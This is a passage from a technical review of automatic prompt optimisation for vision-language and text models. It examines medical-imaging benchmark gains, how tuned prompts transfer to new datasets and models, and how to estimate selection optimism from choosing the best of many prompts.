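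The median relative gain of 53% corresponds to about 12 points. The largest gains are all on the skin tone task, and without it the median falls to about 9 points. The largest percentage gain was 3,358%, when GEPA raised MedGemma's skin tone score from 1.9 to 65.7. SIMBA raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score from 0.0 to 83.2, a gain that can't be expressed as a percentage because the starting score was zero.

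Random guessing among the three groups would get about a third of the images right, yet five of the ten models scored below 17 with the seed prompt, probably because they gave answers in the wrong form. The permitted answers are "12", "34" and "56", which stand for pairs of types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a classification of skin by how easily it burns and tans. GEPA's prompt for one of the models includes a long explanation of this code. Much of the gain on this task may therefore come from teaching the models how to answer rather than how to judge skin. Such a gain could carry over fully to another hospital that used the same code.

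On the other tasks, the tuned scores are still low. The best result on dermatological diagnosis is 33.0, so the model's three suggestions left out the correct disease about two times out of three. On VQA-RAD, four of the models gained 2.5 points or less even with their best optimiser.

The seed won in five combinations, three of them with MedGemma:

| Model and task | Seed | Best tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|
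| MedGemma 4B, VQA-RAD | 57.0 | 54.3 |
| MedGemma 4B, GastroVision | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| MedGemma 4B, CheXpert | 37.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GastroVision | 24.3 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, CheXpert | 24.8 | 22.2 |

The text of *Prompt Triage* mentions only one combination in which the seed beat every optimiser, Llama 3.2 11B on CheXpert, but the results table shows GEPA ahead of the seed there, 21.9 to 21.0.

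MedGemma's seed prompt scored 37.5 on CheXpert, the highest score on that task in the experiment. Random search lowered it to 32.7, MIPROv2 to 31.1, SIMBA to 26.6 and GEPA to 25.7. Singhvi and colleagues note that worked examples often contributed little on CheXpert and that the images could overfill the context window, the amount of input a model can take at once. But if SIMBA ran as the current code does, its final comparison included the seed, so the prompt it returned must have scored at least as well as the seed on the 500 training examples. The 10.9-point drop on the test images would then reflect selection optimism, some difference between the training and test sets, or both. Scores on training-set examples that SIMBA had not used would separate the two, but the paper reports only test scores.

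Another pattern on CheXpert suggests that some tuned prompts stopped the models from using the image. Six of the results, from three models and all four optimisers, are exactly 20.4, with no variation over the three runs. Singhvi and colleagues attribute identical scores to runs converging on similar prompts, but that can't explain why different models got the same score. The shared score would make sense if these prompts led the models to give one fixed answer for every X-ray.

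### Precision

Small test sets limit what the skin results can show. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 104 images and an accuracy of 85%, the margin of error on skin tone is 7 points either way, so differences of a few points between the best models mean little. On VQA-RAD, which has 451 questions, the margin at 50% accuracy is still 4.6 points.

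Singhvi and colleagues report intervals for the variation between three optimisation runs. Each run used different training examples but the same 104 test images, so averaging the runs doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from such a small test set. With three runs, a standard 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way, and some of the intervals are very wide. For example, MedGemma tuned with random search averaged 27.6 ± 72.4 on skin tone. Eight of the 200 tuned averages have a margin above 30 points, all on this task. A hospital that ran the optimiser once could get a prompt that performs much better or much worse than the average.

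Even so, the large gains are hard to dismiss. The seed prompt's score lies below the interval around the best tuned score for all ten models on skin tone and nine of the ten on diagnosis. Across all five tasks, it falls inside that interval in 13 of the 45 apparent improvements, mostly on CheXpert and VQA-RAD.

The headline figures also use the best of four optimisers by test score, a choice that requires the test labels. Using SIMBA everywhere gives a median relative gain of 46%, with 40 improvements, 2 ties and 8 losses. Even 46% may be slightly high, because SIMBA was the optimiser that did best on these test sets. Correcting for choosing the best of several prompts requires scores on individual images.

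### Passages that may not carry over

Singhvi and colleagues print samples of the tuned prompts, and some passages would transfer to new data better than others. The definition of the Fitzpatrick scale in GEPA's skin-tone prompt is correct at any hospital. MIPROv2's prompt for VQA-RAD includes instructions for Qwen2.5-VL-72B to determine whether the grey–white matter junction in a brain MRI is altered, and then to look for abnormalities in a CT scan. These sound like individual training questions turned into instructions for every image. They don't seem to have lowered the score on VQA-RAD, where the model averaged 59.1 with MIPROv2 and 58.8 with the seed prompt.

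SIMBA's prompt for diagnosis with Llama 3.2 90B advises the model to include seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth), melanoma and moles in its three suggestions for small, dark, round lesions with a clear border. This is nearly a fixed answer, so its success rate depends on which diseases are common in the dataset. The prompt also treats a ruler in the photograph as a sign that the lesion is small, which would mislead the model at a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler. Testing on new images from the same dataset would probably not reveal either weakness.

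### Tests at an outside site

A literature search up to early December 2026 found no study that automatically tuned a medical VLM's prompt at one site and compared it with the seed prompt at another. In *Adaptive diagnostic reasoning framework for pathology with multimodal large language models* (2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues tuned prompts on 60 to 200 labelled tissue images and describe training and test sets drawn from the same dataset. Two of their datasets share the task of classifying breast tissue as normal or invasive carcinoma, so testing each prompt externally on the other dataset would take little extra work. *Geometry-Aware Distillation for Prompt Tuning Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies learned prompt vectors on 11 datasets but warns that its results may not transfer to other scanners, patient groups or imaging protocols.

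A study can have "multicenter" in its title without testing its prompt on data from outside centres. *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models* used written records from 30 medical centres, and took both the 50 cases for refining the prompt and the 200 test cases from that same pool.

The closest result with numbers involves hand-built prompts and no images. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation*, had language models turn a radiologist's written findings from a liver MRI into a list of diagnoses. They developed the prompts at a hospital in Chongqing and tried two of them unchanged on 1,009 reports from a second centre. One contained detailed instructions, and the other added 25 sample reports from the first hospital. The score is a weighted sum,

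0.4 × similarity of wording + 0.2 × diagnostic terms matched + 0.4 × agreement on priority

where the last part rewards listing the most urgent findings first. These are the results on a scale of 100:

| Model and site | Instructions only | With 25 sample reports | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2, first hospital | 72.7 | 77.0 | 4.2 |
| Kimi-K2, second centre | 61.5 | 67.3 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, first hospital | 70.9 | 76.1 | 5.2 |
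| DeepSeek-V3, second centre | 65.1 | 69.1 | 4.0 |

Both prompts scored lower at the second centre, but the sample reports still helped. The retained gain from the sample reports is 1.37 for Kimi-K2 and 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3. Given the published standard deviations, neither figure is clearly different from 1.

The separate parts of the score are less reassuring. For DeepSeek-V3, the sample reports raised the share of matched diagnostic terms from 68.2% to 71.3% at the first hospital. At the second centre, it fell from 55.4% to 54.7%, while similarity of wording rose by almost 10 points. At least for this model, the sample reports seem to have transferred writing style better than diagnostic accuracy.

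Wang and colleagues did not test their simplest prompt at the second centre, so we don't know how much of the gain from the detailed instructions carried over. When they adapted the instructions' terminology and ranking of diagnoses to that centre but kept the original sample reports, Kimi-K2's score rose from 67.3 to 72.3 and DeepSeek-V3's from 69.1 to 71.5. Replacing the sample reports with local ones raised the scores to 77.4 and 76.8. Part of this second increase may come from the scoring, since they added synonyms to the list of accepted terms for some of the adapted prompts.

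### Testing the seed at both sites

An untuned prompt can also perform much worse on new data. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, two language models with no task-specific training sorted patients' messages into eight classes. Their F1 scores fell by about 20 points when the messages came from another platform. If the study had tested only tuned prompts, the same drop would have looked like overfitting.

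On chest X-rays, the effect of a prompt's wording can depend strongly on which institution the images come from. *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLMs with fixed prompts on images from three institutions. On images from PadChest, a Spanish hospital dataset, MedGemma reported no findings as present in 21,862 judgements when it had to cover all six findings in one answer, but it reported some when each finding had its own yes-or-no question. At all three institutions, LLaVA-Med answered "absent" every time when the findings were combined and "present" every time when they were asked about separately.

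Accuracy can hide this kind of failure. Each of the six findings appears in fewer than 10% of the labelled PadChest images, so a model that always answers "absent" is right more than 90% of the time. In the intensive-care dataset MIMIC-CXR, where the findings are present in 19% to 97% of the labelled cases, the same model would be right between 3% and 81% of the time, depending on the finding. An optimiser that maximised accuracy on PadChest could therefore choose a prompt that makes the model give the same answer every time, which would be useless in intensive care. Yu and colleagues caution that the three datasets were labelled differently, so some of the variation between sites may come from the labels rather than the models.

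An outside test of *Prompt Triage* would need the four scores used to calculate the retained gain, with deployment images from a hospital whose data weren't used in the search. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are a convenient pair for chest X-rays because the same program labelled the CheXpert training set and MIMIC-CXR. Testers should choose the optimiser and final prompt before seeing any outside scores. They should report sensitivity to each finding as well as overall accuracy, to detect whether the model is giving the same answer for every image. Monitoring incoming scans can reveal a new scanner or patient mix, but it doesn't show which prompt is better.

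The number of images depends on how often the two prompts disagree. Suppose the tuned prompt corrects the seed on 21% of images and spoils a correct answer on 9%, a net gain of 12 points. The standard error of that gain on n images is

√((0.21 + 0.09 − 0.12²) / n)

With 104 images, as in the skin tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points, so even a gain of this size would be barely distinguishable from zero. About 300 images per site would reduce the margin to 6 points, and about 1,200 to 3 points. If several images come from the same patient, the test needs more images because errors on that patient's images tend to be correlated.

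## Written prompts moved to other datasets and other models

A written prompt is easy to copy to another model or dataset, but the medical studies give little evidence of how well it works after the move. Most of the evidence comes from everyday images or from tasks without images. When researchers moved prompts to a new model and kept the data the same, the prompts kept part of their advantage. Results on new data varied much more. Some moved prompts did better than prompts tuned on the new data, but in the worst case a moved prompt scored a third as much as one tuned on that data.

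### An optimiser that inspects the failed images

Many optimisers use only text, even when the task involves images. They give a language model the question, the wrong answer and the correct answer, but not the image. If the question is about a chart, the language model therefore cannot identify that the answering model overlooked a small axis label.

The CMVF (Cross-Modal Visual Feedback) optimiser from Liu and colleagues also uses the images. In each of its 20 rounds, it first runs the current prompt on the training set and collects the wrong answers. A second, stronger VLM then looks at the image and question for each wrong answer and describes the visual details relevant to the question. At this stage, the second VLM isn't shown the first model's answer or the correct one, because it could invent a visual explanation to fit either.

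In each round, the second VLM then reads the descriptions and both answers for up to 30 failures and summarises what the model repeatedly missed. It rewrites the prompt so that the model checks for those things. The validation set determines which round's prompt to keep. The final prompt is ordinary text, so using it requires no extra model calls.

Liu and colleagues tested CMVF on 12 datasets, each with 150 training examples, 150 validation examples and the full test set. They used eight of the datasets, five medical and three general, to compare CMVF with five text-only optimisers on four models. These are the average test accuracies over three runs, in percent:

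| Model | CMVF | Best text-only optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.0 | 72.0 (DSPy) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.1 | 58.6 (TextGrad) |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 58.7 | 55.6 (ProTeGi) |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 55.9 | 53.8 (DSPy) |

On the other four datasets, which they tested only with Qwen3.5-4B, CMVF averaged 73.9% and the best rival 70.6%.

CMVF rewrites prompts in much the same way as TextGrad, but it averaged 75.0% on Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 70.3% for TextGrad. To find the source of the gain, Liu and colleagues gave the optimiser the same amount of additional feedback without letting it see the images, which reached 71.9%. General captions of the images gave 72.2%, and descriptions tied to the question gave 72.8%. The summary of repeated errors added the remaining 2.2 points, so finding a pattern across many failed images helped more than describing each one.

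CMVF also had the smallest average gap between validation and test accuracy of the six optimisers. Liu and colleagues plot the gaps but do not list their values. They credit the summary step, which they think keeps the prompt from fitting isolated errors. Some gap is likely with any optimiser here, since an accuracy of 75% on 150 examples has a standard error of 3.5 points and the search keeps the best of about 20 prompts. Because the test examples come from the same benchmarks, a small gap is evidence only that choosing the best prompt on the validation set did little to inflate its accuracy there.

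The prompts give some idea of what can go wrong without the images. TextVQA questions require reading text in a photograph, such as a sign or a label. One of TextGrad's prompts for this dataset included the phrase "explicitly ignoring any text", followed by a qualification about text that the model could not verify by looking. CMVF's prompt told the model to scan the whole image and read small text. TextGrad averaged 63.8% on TextVQA, the lowest of the six optimisers, and CMVF averaged 71.5%.

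That one instruction probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a model that really ignored text could hardly answer 64% of these questions correctly. Another optimiser, OPRO, produced a prompt that asked the model to imagine its mind as a still pond, and that prompt averaged 69.1%. Although reading a prompt can reveal a bad instruction, it is a poor way to predict the score.

### The same questions on another model

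Liu and colleagues also applied the CMVF prompts tuned on the other three models to Qwen3.5-4B without changes. The table compares these prompts with ones tuned on Qwen3.5-4B itself.

| Optimiser | Model used for tuning | Eight-dataset average | TextVQA | RealWorldQA | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMVF | Qwen3.5-4B | 75.0 | 71.5 | 91.3 | 81.4 |
| CMVF | Phi-3.5-vision | 73.1 | 69.7 | 87.0 | 84.3 |
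| CMVF | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 72.1 | 65.5 | 84.3 | 80.5 |
| CMVF | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.5 | 66.1 | 84.8 | 83.2 |
| DSPy | Qwen3.5-4B | 72.0 | 66.3 | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| TextGrad | Qwen3.5-4B | 70.3 | 63.8 | 84.8 | 78.6 |

All three moved prompts beat TextGrad on average, the comparison Liu and colleagues emphasise. DSPy is a stronger baseline, and only the prompt from Phi-3.5-vision has a noticeable lead over it. The prompt from LLaVA is level with DSPy, and the one from Qwen2.5-VL is slightly behind. The moved prompts keep between 26% and 60% of the 4.7-point lead over TextGrad that CMVF has when tuned on Qwen3.5-4B. These percentages aren't retained gains in the usual sense, because they are measured against a competing method's prompt rather than the seed.

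The drop in score varies by dataset. On RealWorldQA, which has questions about everyday scenes, the moved prompts score 4 to 7 points below the prompt tuned on Qwen3.5-4B. On ChartQA, two of them score higher than the tuned prompt. Advice to read the axes and units first probably helps any model that reads charts, but which objects a model overlooks in a street scene may depend more on the model.

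The table has no TextGrad or DSPy prompts tuned on another model, so it can't show whether CMVF's prompts transfer better than others. Qwen3.5-9B wrote all the CMVF prompts, and its wording may suit Qwen3.5-4B particularly well because the two models belong to the same family.

This test changes the model but not the data. Liu and colleagues present it as an answer to the concern that a prompt could overfit to a dataset as well as to a model, but it can only address overfitting to a model. A rule that fits one dataset's conventions, such as counting tomatoes as vegetables, would raise the score of any model tested on that dataset and could still cause errors on another dataset. Success on several models could even make a prompt with such a rule look more general than it is.

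### Text prompts on new datasets

The clearest early evidence on moving prompts to new data is text-only and uses GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tuned prompts on one dataset and tested them on another for the same task. They used APE, an optimiser that gives a language model some inputs with their correct outputs and has it infer the instruction. In most of the comparisons below, APE used 36 training and 36 validation examples and selected from six prompts.

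The dataset a prompt came from hardly mattered on some tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but mattered a great deal on others. Prompts tuned on reviews from the shopping site Flipkart averaged 69.1% on Yelp reviews, compared with 79.7% for prompts tuned on Yelp and 78.7% for a hand-written prompt.

The best Flipkart prompt specified a "binary classification" of each review as positive or negative. Both datasets also contain neutral reviews, and a model that followed this instruction would get all of them wrong. The resulting loss of accuracy would be larger in a dataset with a higher share of neutral reviews.

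The loss was even larger on DROP, a dataset of questions about short passages. Li and colleagues tuned prompts on questions with numerical answers and tested them on questions whose answers are words from the passage. These prompts had an F1 score of 20.1, compared with 63.1 for prompts tuned on the same kind of question as the test. The best prompt tuned on numerical questions asked for "a numerical value", which is the wrong form of answer for every test question.

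They then tried to reduce these losses with Generalized Prompt Optimization (GPO), a method that uses unlabelled examples from the new dataset. GPO first generates several prompts from the labelled source data. It then labels the new examples with each prompt and keeps an example only if enough prompts produce the same answer, usually five out of six. Finally, it mixes the kept examples with source examples in equal numbers and runs APE on the combined set.

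The table shows scores on the new data. "APE with new inputs" is a simpler version that shows the prompt-writing model some new, unlabelled examples.

| Source and new data | Hand-written | APE on source | APE with new inputs | GPO | APE on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp to Flipkart | 80.0 | 78.4 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 85.1 |
| SocialIQA to OpenbookQA | 60.0 | 71.2 | 77.5 | 78.7 | 80.1 |
| DROP, numbers to words | 37.1 | 20.1 | 16.1 | 27.7 | 63.1 |

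SocialIQA is a multiple-choice test of common sense about social situations, and OpenbookQA is a similar test about elementary science. On OpenbookQA, GPO recovered 84% of the difference in score between prompts tuned on the source data and prompts tuned on the new data. It recovered 31% on Flipkart and 18% on DROP. Its scores on the source data stayed about the same or rose slightly.

On the first two tasks, most of the improvement didn't require labels. Showing the prompt-writing model the new inputs gave nearly the same result as GPO, perhaps because the inputs showed which details of the source data were not general. This method is much simpler than GPO and would be worth testing with images.

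GPO's agreement rule works only if the prompts make different mistakes. For OpenbookQA, it raised the accuracy of the generated labels from 69.8% to 84.3%. For DROP, accuracy rose only from 3.6% to 3.7%, probably because the prompts all called for numbers and so produced the same wrong answers. GPO's score on DROP also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12 points over five runs, and its average was still below the hand-written prompt's.

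The choice of baseline also changes the conclusion. On OpenbookQA, the prompt tuned on SocialIQA scores 8.9 points below one tuned on the new data, which sounds like a failure to transfer. But it beats the hand-written prompt by 11.2 points, a larger lead than the 4.3 points it has on SocialIQA itself. Switching to it would be a good decision, and tuning again on local data would be a better one. (Each test had only 150 questions, so gains of a few points are uncertain.)

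Prompts tuned on OpenbookQA did at least as well on all three common-sense datasets as prompts tuned on those datasets. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because OpenbookQA has the most varied vocabulary and covers more of the words in the other two. They also tried to predict transfer from the difference in label frequencies, measured by

D_KL = Σ_y p_S(y) ln(p_S(y) / p_T(y))

where p_S(y) and p_T(y) are the shares of label y in the source and new data. For reviews, the source with the most similar label frequencies generally gave the best prompt. This did not hold for the common-sense questions, where similarity of vocabulary was a better guide. Neither measure could predict how large a loss would be.

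### Long prompts with narrow rules

TextReg, Fu and colleagues' method for discouraging long prompts with narrow rules, targets this kind of failure but has been tested only on text. In each round, a language model sorts the proposed changes into general rules, patches for particular cases and changes of style, and keeps only the general rules. TextReg records how often each rule recurs across batches of training examples, because a recurring correction is more likely to be general. If the revised prompt still grows too much or becomes narrower, the next revision includes a request to shorten or generalise it.

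Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on three tasks and tested them on harder or related ones. They tuned prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. They did the same with a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them. For arithmetic, they tested the prompts on two other collections of word problems.

Tuning used Qwen2.5-7B, and the tuned prompts were then tested on four other models. The averages below cover all four of those models, with four tuning runs for each optimiser. The chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step, was not tuned.

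| Prompt | Logic puzzles | Object swaps | Arithmetic | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 52.3 | 54.3 | 91.5 | 66.0 |
| TextGrad | 48.0 | 58.5 | 88.9 | 65.1 |
| REVOLVE | 49.1 | 60.5 | 90.8 | 66.8 |
| TextReg | 54.2 | 66.2 | 91.4 | 70.6 |

TextGrad's prompts did worse than the untuned prompt in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and test, and tied in three. TextReg's prompts did better than the untuned prompt in 21. TextReg's advantage depends heavily on which prompt it is compared with. Its largest gain over TextGrad was 11.8 points, on five-object logic puzzles with Phi-3.5-mini, but it beat the untuned prompt there by only 0.9 points. In arithmetic, TextReg avoided TextGrad's loss but did not improve on the untuned prompt. The object-swap task was the only one where TextReg beat both TextGrad and the untuned prompt by a large margin.

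Because the model and the data changed together, these results can't show how much of TextGrad's loss came from each. A prompt may contain a rule that fails with seven objects, or it may have suited Qwen2.5-7B better than the test models. Testing the tuned and untuned prompts with the old and new models on both the old and new data would separate the two effects. The accuracy on the old data would also show whether tuning had improved the prompt in the first place.

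The evidence against narrow rules is stronger than the evidence against long prompts. Removing any of TextReg's three components, including the one that filters out case-specific feedback, lowered average accuracy on the new puzzles. In the image experiments by Liu and colleagues, prompt length predicted accuracy poorly. CMVF's prompts averaged about 205 tokens, slightly more than those of TextGrad and REVOLVE, and had higher accuracy. DSPy's prompts were even longer, but they were the best text-only prompts on two of the four models.

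### A research agent tuned and tested on separate topics

Some optimisers copy training answers into the prompt. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, studied how much this matters, again without images. Their agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. They used GEPA, which revises prompts by examining failures, to tune the instructions for the agent's two parts, a planner and a searcher.

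They used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing, and no topic appeared in more than one set. The score for each report was

R = a(w_1 q_1 + w_2 q_2 + w_3 q_3 + w_4 q_4)

where a depends on whether the answer is correct, and the q's measure whether the links work, the sources are relevant, they support the claims and the numbering is right. The w's are fixed weights. Language models judged most of these points. The table shows the gain over the seed prompt in three tuning runs, on a scale where the maximum score is 1.

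| Run | Validation gain | Test gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

The tuned prompt was better on new topics every time, but the gain on validation was 1.3 to 2.6 times the gain on new topics. Judging by how much the gain varied among the test tasks, an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065, so gaps between the two gains as different as 0.034 and 0.160 could come from much the same amount of overfitting. The gap in one tuning run with a small validation set is therefore a poor predictor of the gap in the next.

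Neither the validation topics nor the test topics appeared in training, and all the topics came from the same collection of news articles. The gap is therefore mostly selection optimism, which arises because the prompt was chosen for its high validation score, and not a loss to distribution shift. Lumer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and attribute the gap to choosing a prompt on a small validation set with noisy judges.

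Nearly half the words in the best prompt from the first run were in lists of training questions and answers. To see whether these lists helped, Lumer and colleagues tested the prompt on the same 24 training questions. It gained 0.090, about the same as on new topics. The gain should have been much larger if the agent had been looking up answers. However, 24 questions are too few to exclude a moderate benefit. Some of the listed answers were also wrong.

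They then removed the lists and kept the general rules, such as citing one source per claim and checking that the page supports it. On 100 test tasks, the shortened prompt scored 0.047 higher than the seed prompt, and the full prompt scored 0.083 higher. The difference between the shortened and full prompts was within the margin of error, so the rules account for at least a substantial part of the improvement.

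These lists seem to have been mostly harmless clutter, unlike the narrow instructions in the prompts from Li and colleagues, probably because the agent had no reason to use a memorised fact about a central bank when the question was about something else. An instruction to answer only "positive" or "negative", however, affects every review. The most dangerous narrow rules to leave in a prompt when moving it are therefore those that apply to every input, especially rules about permitted answers, format and default choices.

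The kind of feedback also mattered. When GEPA received only an overall score, without separate comments on links, relevance and support, the average test gain fell from 0.075 to −0.021. There were only two runs of each version, but the result fits CMVF's results with images. An optimiser is more likely to write a rule that works elsewhere if its feedback includes the reason an answer failed.

### Evidence from images

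For CLIP, there is direct evidence on written prompts and new classes. Du, Sun and Snoek (2024), in *IPO*, had GPT-3.5 write templates with a gap for the class name. It saw the 20 best templates so far with their accuracy and loss, and proposed five more in each of 100 steps. The template with the highest accuracy won. These are the average accuracies on the usual 11 datasets, with the retained gain on new classes calculated against the hand-written prompts:

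| Prompt | Images per class | Base classes | New classes | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0 | 69.34 | 74.22 | |
| IPO | 1 | 71.76 | 77.00 | 1.15 |
| IPO | 16 | 79.92 | 80.51 | 0.59 |
| CoOp | 16 | 82.69 | 63.22 | −0.82 |

With one image per class, IPO's templates beat the hand-written prompts on the new classes of all 11 datasets. The average gain was 2.8 points, but it falls to 1.3 without the satellite images of EuroSAT, where accuracy on new classes rose from 64.05% to 82.13%. As with OPRO's still pond, reading the EuroSAT template doesn't explain why it works, since it refers to "vehicles in the satellite image" although the classes are types of land such as forest and pasture.

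The results with 16 images per class look much better than CoOp's, but they need an independent check. Du and colleagues report that changing the template raised accuracy on EuroSAT's base classes from 56.48% to 94.25%. On ImageNet, their single template reached 72.15%, above both CoOp's trained vectors and the ensemble of hand-written prompts in the CoOp paper. That would be a surprisingly large effect for a few words shared by all 1,000 classes. Two tables in the paper also give identical scores for different methods, so at least one table probably contains an error.

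Du and colleagues also tested the ImageNet template on the other ten datasets. It averaged 66.88%, compared with 65.74% for CoCoOp and an estimated 65.1% for hand-written prompts. The published average of 67.36% includes ImageNet itself. If the scores are right, about a third of the 5.4-point gain on ImageNet carried over when both the images and the classes changed.

A prompt for a generative VLM can also include a picture. In *Multimodal Prompt Optimization* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an optimiser called MPO examines failures and then revises both the text and a description of a reference image. An image generator draws a new picture from the description, edits the old one or blends several. For bird species that look alike, the picture can show differences that would take a long paragraph to explain.

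MPO tests new prompts more often if their parent prompts scored well. It starts each prompt with ten imaginary results at its parent's estimated accuracy, then updates the estimate with real ones. This reduced the number of evaluations needed by 42% compared with starting without the imaginary results. However, if a parent scored well partly by luck, the new prompt's estimate will also tend to be too high, at least until enough real results come in.

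On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MPO raised accuracy on diseased plant leaves from 42.2% to 76.4% and on birds from 47.9% to 78.6%. The prompt's text without its picture reached 55.6% on leaves and 64.2% on birds, and its picture with a simple hand-written text reached 50.4% and 58.2%. The two parts depend on each other, so anyone who moves such a prompt should test them together.

Choi and colleagues repeated the search with other models and got similar improvements, but the main tests use the same datasets for tuning and scoring, so they don't measure how well a finished prompt would work on photographs from another source. A reference picture could make the prompt less accurate on new photographs if it shows leaves under laboratory lighting and the new photographs come from a field, but it could help if it draws attention to a symptom that looks the same in both places.

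Another approach does away with the fixed prompt. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MMDynOpt-Agent*, trained a small VLM to write new prompts for each question and send them to a larger one. It begins with a short explanation of the question, reads the larger model's reply, and then either asks a follow-up or gives a final answer. The training reward is

R = −1 + r_f + r_a + λ r_a r_b

where r_f measures correct formatting, r_a the quality of the answer and r_b how few calls and tokens the exchange used. The answer counts only if the format is right, and the saving counts only if the answer is good enough.

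The developers trained the agent with one large model and report that it also works with other large models and on unseen data. The agent writes different prompts every time, so its trained weights carry over rather than any one prompt. There is no single text to check for narrow rules, but the way the agent writes prompts could still come from its training questions. A transfer test would have to keep the agent's weights fixed and compare its final answers on the new data with the large model's answers to the plain questions.

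## Measuring how much of the best prompt's gain is luck

A prompt search usually returns a prompt that beats the seed on the validation set, even if none of the prompts it tried is really better. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, the main source of selection optimism. A short calculation gives its approximate size before the search starts, and the stored answers from all the prompts give a better estimate afterwards.

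### The best of 20 equally good prompts

Suppose the validation set has 150 examples and a new prompt disagrees with the seed on 20% of them, so that on 30 examples one prompt is right and the other wrong. If the two prompts are equally good, these 30 examples split evenly on average. But a split of 19 to 11 isn't rare, and it would make the new prompt look 5.3 points better. The standard error of the measured gain is

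√(0.20 / 150) ≈ 0.0365

or about 3.7 percentage points.

If every prompt is really only as good as the seed, a single prompt's measured gain averages zero, but the highest of 20 measured gains is almost always positive. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest of K errors averages κ_K standard errors, where κ_K is 1.03 for 4 prompts, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With a standard error of 3.65 points, the best of 20 prompts appears on average 1.87 × 3.65, or about 7 points, better than the seed by chance alone. The table gives this average for other searches, still with 20% disagreement.

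| Equally good prompts | 150 examples | 600 examples | 2,400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Four times as many examples halve the lucky gain. Trying 100 prompts instead of 20 raises it by only about a third. (These are averages, so they are lower than the 14-point margin that the worst-case bound gives for 20 prompts and 150 examples.)

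In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated a 500-question test of prompts with the same true accuracy. On average, the best of 3 prompts scored 1.5 points above its true accuracy, the best of 20 scored 3.7 points above and the best of 50 scored 4.0 points above. When one system chose the best of 50 such prompts and another chose the best of 3, the first scored higher in 94% of comparisons. A ranking of prompt optimisers by their best scores could therefore partly reflect how many prompts each one tried.

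In practice the errors of different prompts are correlated, which makes the lucky gain smaller. The search compares every candidate with the same seed on the same examples, so if the seed happens to do badly on them, all the candidates look better. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, describe this with the model

measured gain of prompt k = true gain of prompt k + c + η_k

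where c is an error common to all the candidates and η_k is specific to one of them. The common error can't affect which candidate wins, and on fresh examples it averages zero. Only the variation in η_k creates a winner's curse. In their experiments, this part made up 44% to 60% of the error variance. The lucky gain depends on its square root, so the 6.8 points in the example fall to between 4.5 and 5.3.

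Real differences between the prompts also reduce the share of the gain that is luck. If the true gains have standard deviation s and the specific errors have standard deviation e, the fraction of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real averages

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

With s = 2 points and e = 3.65, h² is 0.23. The best of 20 prompts would lead the average candidate by about 7.8 points, but only 1.8 points of that lead would remain on new data.

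Models that choose their words partly at random add another source of noise, because the same prompt can get a different score on each run. Fang and colleagues recommend repeating the run and averaging the scores. Averaging reduces this noise, but not the noise from having only 150 examples.

### The chance baseline

The calculation above requires the correlation between the prompts, which nobody knows in advance. A paired bootstrap gets round this by working from the recorded answers. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, used it to check whether prompt optimisation helps the group of examples on which a model does worst. They studied three text tasks:

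- CivilComments, where the model decides whether an online comment is toxic. The groups are eight identities that a comment may mention.
- MultiNLI, where it decides whether one sentence contradicts another. The groups are ten genres of text.
- Toxic comments in six languages, with each language as a group.

The candidates were the final prompts from several optimisers, including APE and GEPA, plus 11 versions of the seed that differed only in how strict they told the model to be. Gemma 3 12B answered the questions. For each group, Marchenko and Somov measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples. A prompt's score was its balanced accuracy in its worst group, and its worst-group gain was this score minus the seed's.

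The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the seed and all N candidates on the same test examples and record every answer.
2. Draw a new test set of the same size from these examples, with replacement, so that some examples appear several times and others not at all. Marchenko and Somov draw separately within each combination of group and correct label, which keeps the groups the same size. Every prompt gets the same draw.
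3. Calculate each prompt's gain over the seed on the new set.
4. Repeat this 4,000 times. The middle 95% of a prompt's resampled gains is its confidence interval.
5. Subtract each prompt's original gain from all of its resampled gains. They now vary around zero, as they would if the prompt were no better than the seed.
6. In each resample, find the largest of the N centred gains. The average of these maxima is the chance baseline.

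In symbols, with R resamples, the chance baseline is

B(N) = (1/R) Σ_r max_i (Δ*_{i,r} − Δ_i)

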